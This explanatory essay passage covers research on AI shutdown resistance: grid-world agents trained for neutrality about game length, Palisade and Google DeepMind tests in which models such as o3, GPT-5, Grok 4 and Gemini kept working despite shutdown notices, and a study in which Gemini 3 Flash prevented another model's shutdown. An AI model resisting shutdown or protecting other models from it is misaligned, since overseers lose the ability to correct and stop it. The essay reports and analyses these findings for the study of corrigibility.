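Thornley's Second Theorem assumes that an agent is indifferent between two options if it prefers neither. But an agent can also have a preferential gap, where it prefers neither option and a small improvement to one of them doesn't create a preference. Suppose the fact-finding agent has such gaps between all short runs and all long runs. It can still prefer five facts to four when the runs are the same length, but it has no preference between the short run and the long run in any of the 36 pairs.

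Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to behave this way. In their small grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. They used a reward function designed to encourage two properties:

- **Neutrality** measures how evenly the agent divides its choices among the possible lengths of the game. With two possible lengths, it is 1 bit if the agent chooses each half of the time and 0.47 bits if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time.
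- **Usefulness** compares the number of coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length.

The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that such agents perform much worse, since a longer game may allow an agent to do much more good. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent with perfect scores on both measures chooses each game half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The number of lost coins can grow without limit, although with only two game lengths an agent with perfect scores always collects at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

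A neutral agent in these grid worlds also steps on the button in half of its games. The training removes the agent's preference for longer games but doesn't teach it to avoid the button.

### Language models told to allow shutdown

Palisade Research has tested whether language models resist shutdown when it interrupts a task. In experiments it began to report in 2025, thirteen models worked through a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

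These models had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added one, GPT-5 resisted shutdown 0 percent of the time, o3 2 percent and Grok 4 72 percent. When they made clear that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they gave the instruction priority over all others.

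Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions explain this behavior better than a drive to survive. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition, and used a stricter measure. A model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even a harmless delay counted as a failure. The compliance rates were:

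- 7 percent when the model had no instruction about shutdown
- 84 percent when it knew in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and had to comply
- 100 percent when the instructions also made clear that shutdown had priority and that the model should keep asking for problems

Compliance stayed at 100 percent when the instructions added that a newer model would replace this one, and when the shutdown came after the model had finished its task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these clarified or conflict-free versions. Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well in the team's test than the team's own instructions did.

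The team also found signs that the models might not have taken the situation at face value. When Gemini had no instruction about shutdown and failed to comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 percent of runs. Gemini failed less often after an advance warning, but it considered this possibility in 89 percent of those failures.

The results don't show that clear instructions always work. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. Google DeepMind warns that resistance might return in a modified test, and says that its results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation. The models in these experiments are more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

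A reader commented below the article that unclear instructions and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations. On this view, a model may recognize that staying on would help it finish its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction to shut down. A member of the team replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

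The reader's point fits the theorems, which don't assume that agents value survival for its own sake. If a model's goal is to finish a set of problems, shutting it down early would prevent it from reaching that goal. An instruction that gives shutdown priority changes the goal, and a shutdown after the task is finished doesn't conflict with the original one. But the researchers chose the few goals tested in these experiments, so the results can't show whether most goals would lead a model to resist. Thorstad adds that the Palisade experiments involved only one kind of task and no serious harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resistance.

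Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a 2026 follow-up in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models the opportunity to prevent another model's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7 percent of trials in which it had previously interacted positively with the other model. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. This matters because Google DeepMind had found that models almost never acted to preserve themselves in a related test once the prompts stopped emphasizing their goals.

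Unclear instructions about finishing a task therefore seem less likely to explain this result. The theorems about keeping options open don't explain it directly either, because shutting down another model need not reduce what the first model can do. They would apply if the other model were useful for the first model's goals, or if the first model expected help from it later.

*Shutdown resistance revisited*, BlueDot's one-week replication of the Palisade and Google DeepMind tests, leaves open whether models given Google DeepMind's clearer instructions would resist again if the task were more urgent or the shutdown looked like a system fault.
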